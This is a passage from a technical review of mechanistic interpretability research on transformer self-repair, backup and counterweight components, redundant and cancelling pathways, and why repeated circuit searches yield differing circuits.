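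Rushing and Nanda looked for such neurons in Pythia-160M by ablating head 10.11, which comes just before the final MLP layer. On each of the 2% of tokens where that layer repaired most, they picked the neuron that repaired most. This neuron usually lowered the correct logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit.

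Selection could explain some of that pattern. If an ablation disturbed thousands of neurons at random, the neurons whose contributions rose most would tend to be those that started unusually negative. The size of some individual effects is harder to explain by chance. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Rushing and Nanda chose those cases by the head's direct effect, not by the amount of repair.

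They considered giving an overall share for anti-erasure but decided against it because small changes to the experiment could have altered the figure considerably. In their experience, a few top neurons often added up to most of the layer's repair. But the sum of the largest positive changes can exceed the total, because many other neurons change slightly in both directions and largely cancel out. About 40% of the neurons in the final layer had changes of this kind. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 neurons that repaired most, about a quarter of the layer, accounted for half of all the movement.

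The repair neurons also differed between prompts. For head 10.11, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. An experimenter therefore could not find a fixed set of repair neurons to remove along with the head.

Cancellation between layers is common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that neighbouring layers write in opposing directions on average, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Layers further apart mostly do not oppose each other. One interpretation is that a layer adds candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit.

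*Closed Gates Leak* (2026) disputes that reading. If the next MLP were rejecting particular features, it should damp what the previous layer just wrote more than what that layer wrote at another token. Instead, it damped what the layer had just written less. The paper traces the damping to gated MLPs, in which each neuron has a gate that is supposed to shut off its output. The usual gate functions return slightly negative numbers when closed, so neurons that should be off still write a little, and their combined output opposes the previous layer's.

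If that is right, ablating a layer in such a model also removes some general damping, which could be measured as anti-erasure even if no component had been selectively counteracting that layer's output. This explanation can't account for the erasure in Chinchilla, because McGrath and colleagues describe its MLPs as ordinary two-layer networks without gates.

### Which predictions the studies chose

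The two main studies found that compensation is common, usually partial and very uneven, in several model families and for both whole layers and single heads. They show much less about which predictions receive it. McGrath and colleagues used facts the model could supply and tracked the token it already favoured. Rushing and Nanda concentrated on tokens where a head gave the correct answer unusually strong support, because a head's direct effect is close to zero on most tokens and repair measured as a fraction of such a small effect is meaningless. But both choices favour cases where the component or the answer was strong, and neither study compares repair on confident and uncertain predictions.

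Neither study removed the compensating components along with the original one, either, so neither tests for redundancy directly.

Both also measure repair only of a component's direct contribution to the logits. A head that mainly supplies information to later heads has little direct effect to restore, even if another head could supply the same information. Rushing and Nanda mention that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired, but call this anecdotal. These measurements also exclude the attention self-repair that Edin and colleagues describe, in which softmax moves weight to a position with similar content, because it happens inside a head.

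Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about partial repair when it comes to finding circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error in their measured importance seldom changes which ones belong in the circuit. Wrongly including or excluding a component is more likely when the component is borderline, or on narrow sets of prompts where repair may be complete.

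They are more worried that ablation puts the model into states that no input would produce. Rescaling first looked like a puzzling case of repair but turned out to be a side effect of arithmetic, and they suspect that other cases may be side effects too. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests, in a hybrid vision model, whether compensation is a reaction to any disturbance of a given size. It compares ablations with disturbances of the same size and position that are unrelated to what the block had computed. If size were the cause, both should produce the same amount of compensation. The paper reports that compensation depended on the block's content, which counts against this explanation, at least in that model.

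*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* later applied Rushing and Nanda's formula to head 9.9 and found that repair grew steadily at first and then changed abruptly. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) reports that a Hydra effect emerges in toy models during training. Its score is the largest increase, across pairs of layers, in the later layer's influence after the earlier one is zeroed. A single pair can make the score high, so it detects compensation somewhere in a model but doesn't measure how much of the model has it.

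## Whether compensation is a response to damage or an opposition already present

Most self-repair studies compare a model before and after an ablation and look for later components whose contributions rose. A contribution may rise because the component was dormant until the damage activated it, or because the component was already opposing the removed signal and the ablation ended that opposition. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the backup heads in the John-and-Mary circuit as dormant. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is the release of existing opposition, and they count anti-erasure neurons as an example.

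Opposition is common, and Oskin's count of negative contributions showed how much of it a single prediction can involve. The disagreement matters for redundancy because only a component that takes over must have its own route to the answer, as in the toy model of takeover and erasure.

### Copy suppression

The best-understood case of opposition in an intact model is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers in the John-and-Mary circuit. *Copy Suppression* examines what this head does on ordinary web text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because that word has just appeared. At "and", the head's query matches the token the residual stream currently predicts, so the head attends back to "love". It then lowers the logit of the token it attends to, which leaves more probability for "war".

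The head's weights show both steps, attending to a predicted token and lowering its logit. For 95.72% of tokens in the vocabulary, a query that contains only the prediction of that token makes the head attend most strongly to the token itself. For 84.70%, when the head attends only to that token, the token is among the ten whose logits fall most.

To estimate how much of the head's effect this explains, the researchers kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next, and only the part of that output that lowered those tokens' logits. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's output distribution.

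Head 10.7 can produce self-repair without detecting any damage. Ablating the name movers makes the stream favour "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" less and subtracts less from the "Mary" logit. The head's measured contribution rises, although it still follows the same rule. On the John-and-Mary task, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the net rise in later heads' contributions after the researchers ablated the name movers.

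The same rule can make a head look like a backup. If an experimenter ablates head 10.7, the copied token keeps its high logit, and head 11.10, which also suppresses copies, lowers that logit more than usual.

The backup name movers, which attend more to the right name when the name movers are removed, seem to respond to different information. When the researchers removed the part of the name movers' output that points toward "Mary" in the vocabulary, most backup heads' contributions barely changed. Something else in that output must be suppressing them, and the paper does not identify it.

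### Placing every ablation on one scale

A single ablation can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the lost signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the strength of the disturbance, using their scale for pairs of true and false statements. Suppose a neuron has activation $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner. With $m$ as the midpoint of the two and $\Delta=a(x')-a(x)$, replacing the activation with any value $v$ gives a dose of

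$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

The intact activation has a dose of +1, the midpoint 0, and the partner's activation −1.

If a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, the midpoint is 3, $\Delta$ is −4, and zero ablation gives a dose of −1.5. Zeroing this neuron therefore pushes its activation past the value for the false statement, which does more than remove its evidence that the statement is true. If the neuron's average activation is 2.6, mean ablation gives a dose of −0.2, which is close to neutral. On another pair, with activations of 4 and 3, zero and mean ablation give doses of −7 and −1.8.

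The effect of resample ablation depends on the donor statement. A donor with the same truth value as the original statement leaves the dose near +1 and so hardly disturbs the neuron, while one with the opposite truth value gives a dose near −1.

The dose also varies for name movers in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues measured the dose from mean ablation of two of them on this scale and found a median close to 0 for both. But the dose fell outside the natural range of −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9. Some of the scatter in self-repair between prompts may therefore come from unequal doses.

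### Measuring one component while another is disturbed

The next step is to measure what a later component, $r$, contributes at each dose. Ahmad and colleagues do this with one intervention inside another. They call the neurons that carry much of the verdict the core, and proceed as follows:

1. Set the core to dose $\lambda$ on the original statement, and to the mirror-image value, on the other side of the midpoint, on the partner.
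2. Run the partner statement in this state and save $r$'s activation.
3. Run the original statement in this state twice, once unchanged and once with the saved activation in place of $r$'s own.

The margin is the average logit of the words for the right verdict ("true", "True" and so on, or "false" and its variants) minus the average logit of those for the wrong verdict. The contribution $E_r(\lambda)$ is the margin in the unchanged run minus the margin in the other run. It is positive if $r$ supports the right verdict and negative if $r$ opposes it. The core has the same dose in both runs of step 3, so the direct effect of disturbing it cancels.

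At dose 0, the core's activation is the same on both statements, so any difference between $r$'s activations on the two must come from elsewhere in the model. $E_r(0)$ therefore measures how much $r$ helps with information that did not come through the core.

Ahmad and colleagues propose that, within the natural range, the contribution changes along a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

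The intercept, $\text{own}_r$, is a component's contribution at dose 0, and the slope, $\gamma_r$, is the change in that contribution per unit of dose. The fit uses separate intercepts for true and false statements but one slope for both. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, while one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

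The table compares a hypothetical counterweight, which has an intercept of −0.2 and a slope of −0.8, with a hypothetical dormant backup that switches on abruptly.

| Dose | Core's signal | Counterweight | Dormant backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | intact | −1.0 | 0 |
| +0.5 | half strength | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0 | none | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| −0.5 | half strength, reversed | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| −1 | fully reversed | +0.6 | +0.8 |

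An ablation with a dose of 0 raises the contributions of the backup and the counterweight by 0.8 each, so measuring only the rise would suggest that they compensate equally. But after the ablation the backup supports the right verdict, while the counterweight still opposes it slightly. The counterweight supports the right verdict only at doses below −0.25, where the core promotes the wrong verdict and opposing the core therefore favours the right one.

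### Four models judging true and false statements

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they used only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. In each model the core was one or two MLP neurons. Replacing these neurons' activations with their values on the partner statement reduced the margin, summed over both statements, by 53% to 57%.

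To find components that might respond, the weights were searched for directions that make words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake" much more or less likely. A direction is a fixed vector that a component adds to the residual stream at a varying strength. Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 54 were single MLP neurons and nearly all the others came from attention heads.

The Gemma neuron mentioned earlier, whose contribution changed sign, promotes the word "wrong". In the intact model, it lowered the margin by 1.42 logits on true statements and 0.72 on false ones. With the core fully reversed, it raised the margin by 0.47 and 0.61, respectively. Many other directions moved the same way, although 32 of the 53 that changed sign did so only at doses beyond −1, which no natural input would produce.

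Across the four models, 68 of the 81 directions had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues describe all 68 as following the law, but a nonzero slope shows only that a direction responds to the core, not that its response is linear. A dormant backup that switched on within the tested range would also have a negative slope.

The better evidence against abrupt switching comes from doses that the researchers left out of the fits. They fitted each line at +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% (Mistral) to 91% (Llama) of the variance at these held-out doses, and the median error was 9% of a direction's full range. A line fitted to the dormant backup in the table would miss the backup's value at +0.5 by 42% of its range. Most directions therefore responded gradually, at least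 on average.

The evidence for a straight line is weaker. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error on the same held-out points, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test does not distinguish a straight line from other smooth curves. They claim the law only for doses from −1 to +1 because the responses flatten beyond full reversal.

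Averaging could also hide abrupt switches, because each point in these fits is a mean over hundreds of statements. If a component switched on at a different dose for each statement, its average contribution could still rise smoothly. Ruling this out would require tracking the response on individual statements.

The fitted intercepts are better evidence about spare pathways than the slopes are. Of the 52 counterweights, 33 have negative intercepts in the published fits. These still opposed the right verdict when the core carried no signal, so their rise after an ablation cannot mean that they had taken over from it. The other 19 have positive intercepts. Many of these are close to zero, but a few are larger, including one attention direction in Mistral with an intercept of +0.30 logits. These larger ones support the verdict with information from outside the core.

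### What the weights and the normalization add

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether they could predict from the weights alone which directions would respond. For each direction, they measured the alignment between the vector the core writes and the weights the direction uses to read the stream, and compared it with the alignment for 2,000 random readers in the same layer. The rank correlation between this relative alignment and the size of the slope ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. Before ablating anything, an experimenter could therefore predict roughly which directions would respond most.

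This makes it less likely that the slopes are an artefact of the experiment, but it doesn't favour opposition over dormancy, because a backup that stays inactive while the core is active also has to read the core's output, directly or indirectly. Alignment doesn't indicate the sign of the slope either, and it predicts the size of a direction's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope.

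Rescaling by the final normalization could account for at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. That limit applies to swapped signals, so it doesn't conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30% estimate for deletions. For doses within the natural range, the limit was 0.6%. On false statements in Gemma, rescaling amplified contributions by a nearly constant 8% to 10% as the disturbance grew from full reversal to the strongest dose, while the "wrong" neuron's contribution rose from 0.62 to 2.73 logits. Rescaling therefore can't explain the counterweights in these experiments. An ordinary deletion could still produce both rescaling and counterweights, and these figures don't show how much each would contribute.

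The evidence is narrow for a general claim about self-repair. It comes mainly from one task, with the verdict read at one position, and from directions chosen because they promote or suppress readable words about truth. Ahmad and colleagues warn that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is specific to this selection. The selection could also miss components that compensate by changing where later heads attend.

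### Whether the backup heads were dormant

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the John-and-Mary circuit, where other researchers had already chosen the task and the components. They used 300 prompt pairs that swapped the two names, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of the heads they took from the circuit are in the two layers after the core. Seven of these passed a stricter test of the law that also limited curvature, and all seven had negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127.

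Two of the other three heads barely responded. The response of the third, head 11.10, was curved, apparently because it reads the name movers' signal largely after head 10.7 has altered it. When Ahmad and colleagues included head 10.7 in the core, a straight line explained 97% of the variation in head 11.10's response, up from 41%. This agrees with the copy-suppression account, in which suppression by one head leaves less for the other to suppress.

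From these results they conclude that the backup behaviour Wang and colleagues reported is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. For head 10.7 this is convincing, but for the backup name movers the evidence is thinner. Only four of the eight heads on Wang and colleagues' list are among the seven that followed the law (10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9). Heads 10.1 and 10.6 had slopes too close to zero to establish, and heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the core, where the intervention could not affect them. (Ahmad and colleagues also label head 11.6 a backup, although it isn't on that list.)

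We would also expect a negative slope from any backup head. Wang and colleagues identified these heads because their contributions grew when the name movers were missing, and a negative slope describes the same growth. We need to know what a head contributed before the ablation to tell whether it was dormant or opposing the answer.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the eight backup heads together contributed 0.57 logits to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. Because their combined contribution was positive from the start, the group was neither silent nor opposing the right name, although some individual heads may have been silent.

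In the law's terms, those two totals would correspond to an intercept of about +1.68 and a slope of about −1.11. The comparison is rough, because the totals are direct effects from zeroing three name movers, while Ahmad and colleagues measured total effects from swapping the signals of two. But it shows why "counterweight" is a misleading name for these heads. They support the answer whether or not the name movers are present, though the name movers reduce their contribution to about a third of what it would be without them.

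Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. This supports the account in which the backups provide support once the name movers are gone. If they had merely stopped opposing the name movers, removing the backups as well would take away no support.

The circuit compensates in two ways that look alike in a simple ablation study. The negative heads subtract less, and the backup heads, which already contributed a little, contribute more. Neither way of compensating requires a component that is completely inactive until damage occurs. Ahmad and colleagues say their results do not rule out such a component, and the proof in *Conditional Co-Ablation* shows that one could exist in principle.

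### Whether self-repair protects a prediction

Calling self-repair "protection" suggests that it helps the model keep its answer when a component fails. Whether that is right depends on what the compensating component can contribute by itself.

Suppose a core component adds 4 logits to the right answer's margin over the wrong one, a counterweight subtracts 1 in response to the core, and nothing else affects the margin. The margin is 3. Deleting the core also stops the counterweight's subtraction, so the margin falls to 0. That loss of 3 is 1 less than the core's direct effect of 4, which counts as 1 logit of self-repair, but the model no longer favors the right answer. Now replace the counterweight with a backup that adds nothing while the core is active and 1 logit when it is missing. The margin starts at 4 and falls to 1 when the core is deleted. The self-repair is again 1 logit, but the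 model still favors the right answer.

Deleting the core leaves the same margin whether or not the model has the counterweight. The counterweight only reduces the margin in the intact model. A counterweight with a negative intercept would also reduce the margin after the deletion, because it would still oppose the answer. Released opposition therefore does not protect a prediction against losing the core, however much self-repair it produces.

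The counterweight can offer some protection when the core is wrong. If the core in the example instead subtracted 4 logits from the right answer, the counterweight would add 1 back, which may be useful on ordinary text. *Copy Suppression* reports that head 10.7 makes the model's output less concentrated and reduces its overconfidence, and suggests that such heads may form to limit confident mistakes or to correct naive copying. Either purpose would explain the opposition without assuming that it formed to compensate for damage.

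The backup name movers protect the answer in the sense relevant to redundancy, because they preserve part of the margin when the name movers are missing. This would be true whether the backups had been fully dormant or, as the measurements indicate, partly active.

Self-repair alone is therefore a poor test of the conjecture about confident predictions. A counterweight opposes a stronger core signal more strongly, so more opposition disappears when the core is deleted. Confident predictions could show more self-repair for this reason even if they had no more spare pathways than uncertain ones.

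## Several routes to the same answer in the undamaged model

Most evidence on backups comes from models that researchers have damaged. It shows that another route can support an answer, but not whether that route contributes in the undamaged model. The undamaged model may not use a route that could produce the answer, and it may use one that is insufficient alone. Studies of factual recall, arithmetic and multi-step questions give evidence of both kinds of route, and much of their disagreement comes from what they count as a separate route.

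### Several paths to one fact

Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a model should predict "German". Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, ask which layers have to process the name "Angela Merkel" before the model can do this. They look for a path, meaning a set of layers that can process the name without help from the others. Their procedure has three steps:

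1. Lock. They freeze the residual stream at the name's position after a chosen layer, so that later layers add nothing there. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" becomes the endpoint.
2. Isolate. They send the name's starting vector through only some of the layers up to the endpoint, each taking the output of the one chosen before it. The skipped layers receive activations from "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", so anything they pass to later words concerns Gates. The search always makes the longest jump that preserves the answer. In the paper's example, a jump from the start to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but a jump to layer 4 works, and the next jump reaches layer 8. The result is the primary path.
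3. Search again. They repeat the isolation step without the endpoint, so that the path can finish at any depth.

Hochman and colleagues ran this on 2,000 facts for each of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), using only facts that the model completed correctly. The second search found a path different from the first for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The alternative paths were longer and ended much deeper:

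| Average | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers on the path | 4.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| Last layer (counting from 0) | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |

(The paper's own lengths are one higher because they include the starting vector.)

Each path is a chain, because each layer builds on the one before and the search has already skipped every layer it could. The two paths form an OR arrangement, in which either one is enough to produce the answer. The model can therefore need several steps in series to recall a single fact and still have more than one series available. The alternative paths are also fairly robust, since they produce the right answer even while the skipped layers send information about the wrong person.

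The 80% figure is weaker evidence of how separate the paths are, because it includes any alternative that differs from the primary path by even one layer. Maps of layer use, added up over all the facts, show that alternatives rely more on deep layers, but they don't show how often the two paths for one fact had nothing in common. For about a third of the facts in each model (35.4% and 32.8%), joining the beginning of the primary path to the end of the alternative gave a third working path, so the paths seem more interconnected than separate.

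The right answer often depends on more than the vector at the end of a primary path. Hochman and colleagues gave that vector to all later layers and fed information about the wrong person to all earlier ones. Llama lost the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. In those cases, later words also had to read the name at earlier steps along the path.

The depth of the alternative paths depends partly on what the skipped layers are fed. When Hochman and colleagues fed them the path's own latest output instead of information about another person, the paths stayed about the same length but ended later, at an average of layer 17.7 in Llama (up from 13.9) and 20.9 in Qwen (up from 18.1). The researchers suggest that the conflicting information had forced the model to compute the fact earlier.

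A more serious difficulty is that the layers on an alternative path receive inputs they would never get in a normal run. A deep layer might receive a vector that only two or three layers have processed, when normally every earlier layer would have added to it. The experiment shows that the layer can do the work under those conditions. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use the deeper layers this way in a normal run, and that the paths may be remnants of training.

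### Routes that run side by side

Attribution graphs address this gap by describing which routes contributed to an answer during one run of the undamaged model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The nodes of a graph are mostly features, which are units that each tend to represent one recognisable concept, such as Texas. The connections show how much each feature contributed to activating later ones.

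*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), a philosophy paper that draws on these graphs, gives the sum 36 + 59 as one example of two pathways working at the same time. One uses stored associations between sums and answers to estimate that the total is around 92. The other uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that the total ends in 5. Together they give 95.

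These pathways are parallel but not redundant. The estimate alone would fit any number in the low nineties, and the final digit alone would fit 85 or 105 as well as 95. The answer depends on both, so removing either pathway should damage it, as in an AND arrangement. Queloz and Beckmann therefore distinguish pathways that have to combine from circuits that can each do the whole task.

In the graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", two routes contribute to the answer "Austin" in the same run. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The other runs directly from Dallas to Austin. The graph doesn't establish that the direct route would still give "Austin" without the Texas features, because its contribution may be too small to decide the answer alone. Testing this would require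 an intervention on the Texas features.

Lindsey and colleagues made such an intervention on a medical prompt that describes a pregnant woman with abdominal pain and high blood pressure and asks which other symptom a doctor should check for. In the graph, her symptoms activate a feature for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, which then activates features for its other symptoms, and the model answers "visual disturbances". Features for a bile-duct or gallbladder disorder are also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia feature, the model's first choice became "decreased appetite", a sign of the other disorder. The parallel route supported a competing answer, so the original answer depended on the preeclampsia feature.

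Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing* that the graphs trace a "replacement model", in which a more interpretable component stands in for the MLP layers and approximates what they do. A shortcut in the graph may therefore not exist in the original model, and interventions are needed to check.

### A replaceable route may still be in use

A model can be using a route even when deleting that route barely affects its performance, as He and Wu (2026) show in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* They were testing a theory of consciousness, but their experiment applies to any model with two routes for the same information. They used a small language model with 6.9 million parameters. It is not a standard transformer, and its modules exchange information through a shared channel called a workspace. One module has access to who holds each object and another to where each person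 is, so answering "Where is the football?" requires a message from the first to the second.

Their main test replaces that message with one from another input. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu copy the first module's message from the second input into the run on the original one. The possible answers then distinguish three cases:

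- "Room" means that the transplanted message had no effect.
- "Kitchen" means that the message already contained the other input's answer and the receiving module passed it on.
- "Hospital" means that the message said who has the football and the receiving module looked up that person in its own memory.

In the standard version, where the workspace is the only route between modules, 97% of transplants produced the third answer. He and Wu then trained two models with a second route between the modules. They switched off the workspace in half of the training examples, so the models learned to answer by either route. They also studied two models in which one module can read everything and so doesn't need the workspace.

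| Model | Cost of zeroing the workspace | Effect of the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace only | 69–78 percentage points of accuracy | 97% of answers combine the two inputs |
| Two routes, first model | 22 of 512 answers | 76 answers move to the combined one |
| Two routes, second model | 6 of 512 answers | 134 answers move to the combined one |
| One module reads everything | 31 of 2,048 answers | no answer changes |

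Zeroing cannot distinguish a replaceable workspace from an unused one. The second two-route model loses 1.2% of its answers when the workspace is zeroed, and the models that hardly use the workspace lose 1.5%. The transplant does distinguish them, redirecting 134 answers in the second two-route model and none in the models that hardly use the workspace. Random noise of matching size moved only 3 and 2 answers in the two-route models, so the content of the message was responsible. Zeroing also ranks the two-route models in the wrong order, since the transplant redirects answers more often in the model that loses fewer answers to zeroing.

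Suppose the workspace adds 3 units of support for looking up Jeff, and the second route adds 2. Zeroing the workspace leaves Jeff ahead by 2, so the answer stays the same. Transplanting a message about Bill into the workspace gives Bill 3 units and Jeff 2, so the answer changes. On the dose scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, zeroing takes the signal to 0 and the transplant takes it to −1. Li and Janson call this kind of transplant spoofing. It is useful here because He and Wu want to know whether the model uses a route, even one it doesn't need.

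The two-route models were trained to be redundant, and their training included practice with the workspace switched off. The experiment therefore proves that a route can be in use even when it is replaceable, but it doesn't show how common this is. He and Wu also tried the transplant in an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on a task where the model writes a name and later looks it up in a table of codes. Transplanting the representation of a different name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. This confirms that the test works in a pretrained model, but not that the model had a second route for the name.

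The same reasoning applies to the factual paths. Locking the stream at "Angela Merkel" after layer 4 removes whatever later layers would have added there, much as zeroing does. If the model still answers correctly, it doesn't need those additions, but they may still contribute when present. One could test this by leaving the early layers alone and replacing only what the later layers add with what they add for Bill Gates. A shift from "German" towards "English" would suggest that later layers normally supply the fact as well. Hochman and colleagues did not report this test. They replaced the whole stream after the end of the primary path with the other person's, and the model no longer gave the correct answer in over 99% of cases, but this also removes what the early layers added.

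### Routes that cancel

Deletion can also have little effect because the deleted component feeds routes with opposite signs. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, measure this by assigning a separate contribution to every path from input to output. They change the input gradually from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real one, and add up the effect carried by each path along the way. For a path through units with activations $A_0, A_1, \ldots, A_L$, the contribution is

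$$C=\int_0^1\frac{\partial A_L}{\partial A_{L-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial A_1}{\partial A_0}\,\frac{\partial A_0}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Each fraction except the last is the slope of one unit with respect to the unit before it. Multiplying the slopes gives the effect of a small change in the input that travels by this path alone, and the integral adds up those effects. The contributions of all the paths sum exactly to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline.

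Liu and colleagues applied this to a small network that recognises handwritten digits. One neuron in the first hidden layer was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for "3". They examined the 16,384 paths from that neuron to the output and found large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. The positive and negative totals were similar in size to those for other digits, where the same neuron had a large net effect.

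Cancelling routes and redundant routes can both make a component look unimportant, but cutting the routes themselves tells them apart. Suppose either of two redundant routes can supply an output of 2, while two cancelling routes contribute +2 and −2:

| Change in the output | Cut the first route | Cut the second route | Cut both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant routes | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Cancelling routes | −2 | +2 | 0 |

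If a neuron feeds two routes whose effects cancel, deleting it removes both effects and leaves the output unchanged. A researcher who deletes only whole components could therefore wrongly conclude that the neuron does nothing, even though disturbing either route alone would change the output.

Liu and colleagues also found much more cancellation between paths than between neurons. Arithmetic guarantees part of that difference, because splitting a net effect into smaller pieces can reveal cancellation but never hide it. If a neuron contributes +1 in total, its paths might contribute +5 and −4, or just +1, but their absolute values can't add to less than 1. Only the size of the cancellation is informative, and it depends on the baseline. They found similar patterns in a model of the mouse retina and between pairs of attention heads in an image transformer, but did not test a language model.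 Their results fit the language-model evidence from Oskin's count of negative contributions and from the negative name movers.

### Why searches find different circuits

When researchers search for a task's circuit more than once, they often find a different one each time. This could be a sign of real parallel routes, but the circuits could also be several descriptions of one mechanism, or the search could be picking some connections almost arbitrarily. These explanations lead to different expectations:

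| Explanation | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| Parallel routes | The answer survives the removal of either circuit from the full model, but not of both |
| One mechanism, several descriptions | The circuits share a core, work on each other's inputs, and fail together without that core |
| Noise in the search | The circuit changes when one repeats the search or moves a threshold, although the model and task are the same |

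More than one can be true of the same task, since a search often keeps only one connection of an OR arrangement.

In very small models, researchers can rule out noise in the search by trying every candidate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues (2025) did this and found that several different circuits, and several interpretations of them, could pass the usual tests at once. A better search algorithm would not fix this, because the tests don't single out one circuit.

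*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) deliberately looks for different circuits. According to Queloz and Beckmann, the researchers searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could perform a task with all others masked, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. Twenty searches produced several circuits with little overlap. Three connections at first seemed indispensable, but when the researchers excluded any one of them, the search found another circuit that worked.

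The paper also proves a condition under which this has to happen. Let $J_e(x)$ be the estimated contribution of connection $e$ to the logits on input $x$, and let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of connections with little overlap. If the model's margin is at least $\gamma$, and

$$\max_x\Big\|\sum_{e\in A}J_e(x)-\sum_{e\in B}J_e(x)\Big\|_\infty\le\delta<\frac{\gamma}{2}$$

then both sets can preserve the model's accuracy. The left side is the largest difference between the two sets' contributions to any logit. A difference of $\delta$ could lower the right answer by that much and raise its competitor by the same amount, so the margin has to exceed $2\delta$.

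The theorem assumes that two such sets exist and treats the model as approximately linear, so it doesn't show that trained transformers contain them. It does show that the number of circuits that pass an accuracy test depends on the margin. Two sets can differ by almost 3 logits and still count as equally good when the margin is 6, compared with less than 0.5 when it is 1. A search would therefore tend to find more alternatives for a prediction with a wide margin, even if the model had no more pathways for it than for other predictions.

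The experiment has the same limitation as Oskin's small sets of components, because a circuit that works when everything else is masked may not work as a replacement in the full model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues show that seemingly different circuits can be one mechanism. They gave Pythia models a copying task in which the model has to predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common tokens, and added a mixed control. They ran a greedy search three times for each of these five conditions in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

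The model appears to copy rare and common tokens by the same routes, even though the circuits found for different frequency bands differed and those for rare tokens were larger. Connections found only for one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal representations between bands without disrupting the copying. Even within one band, repeated searches found different circuits that did the same job.

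The tests could have missed a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues checked them on models that had one. They trained small transformers to follow two rules. The model copied a token from the prompt when given one cue, and ignored the prompt and used a memorised pairing when given the other. Deleting components confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. The tests could still miss advantages smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model, and differences between features inside one component.

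A shared core does not necessarily contradict *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, where no connection was indispensable. The two papers used different models and different search objectives. A search with no penalty for reuse can select the strongest connections every time, even if the model could work without them. A recurring core identifies the connections the search tends to select, but showing that the model depends on them requires excluding them.

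A circuit can pass or fail depending on how strictly researchers test it. Some studies select a few connections but, when testing the circuit, keep every outgoing connection of each component involved. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Two circuits could therefore seem equally complete only because the test included connections that each of them lacked.

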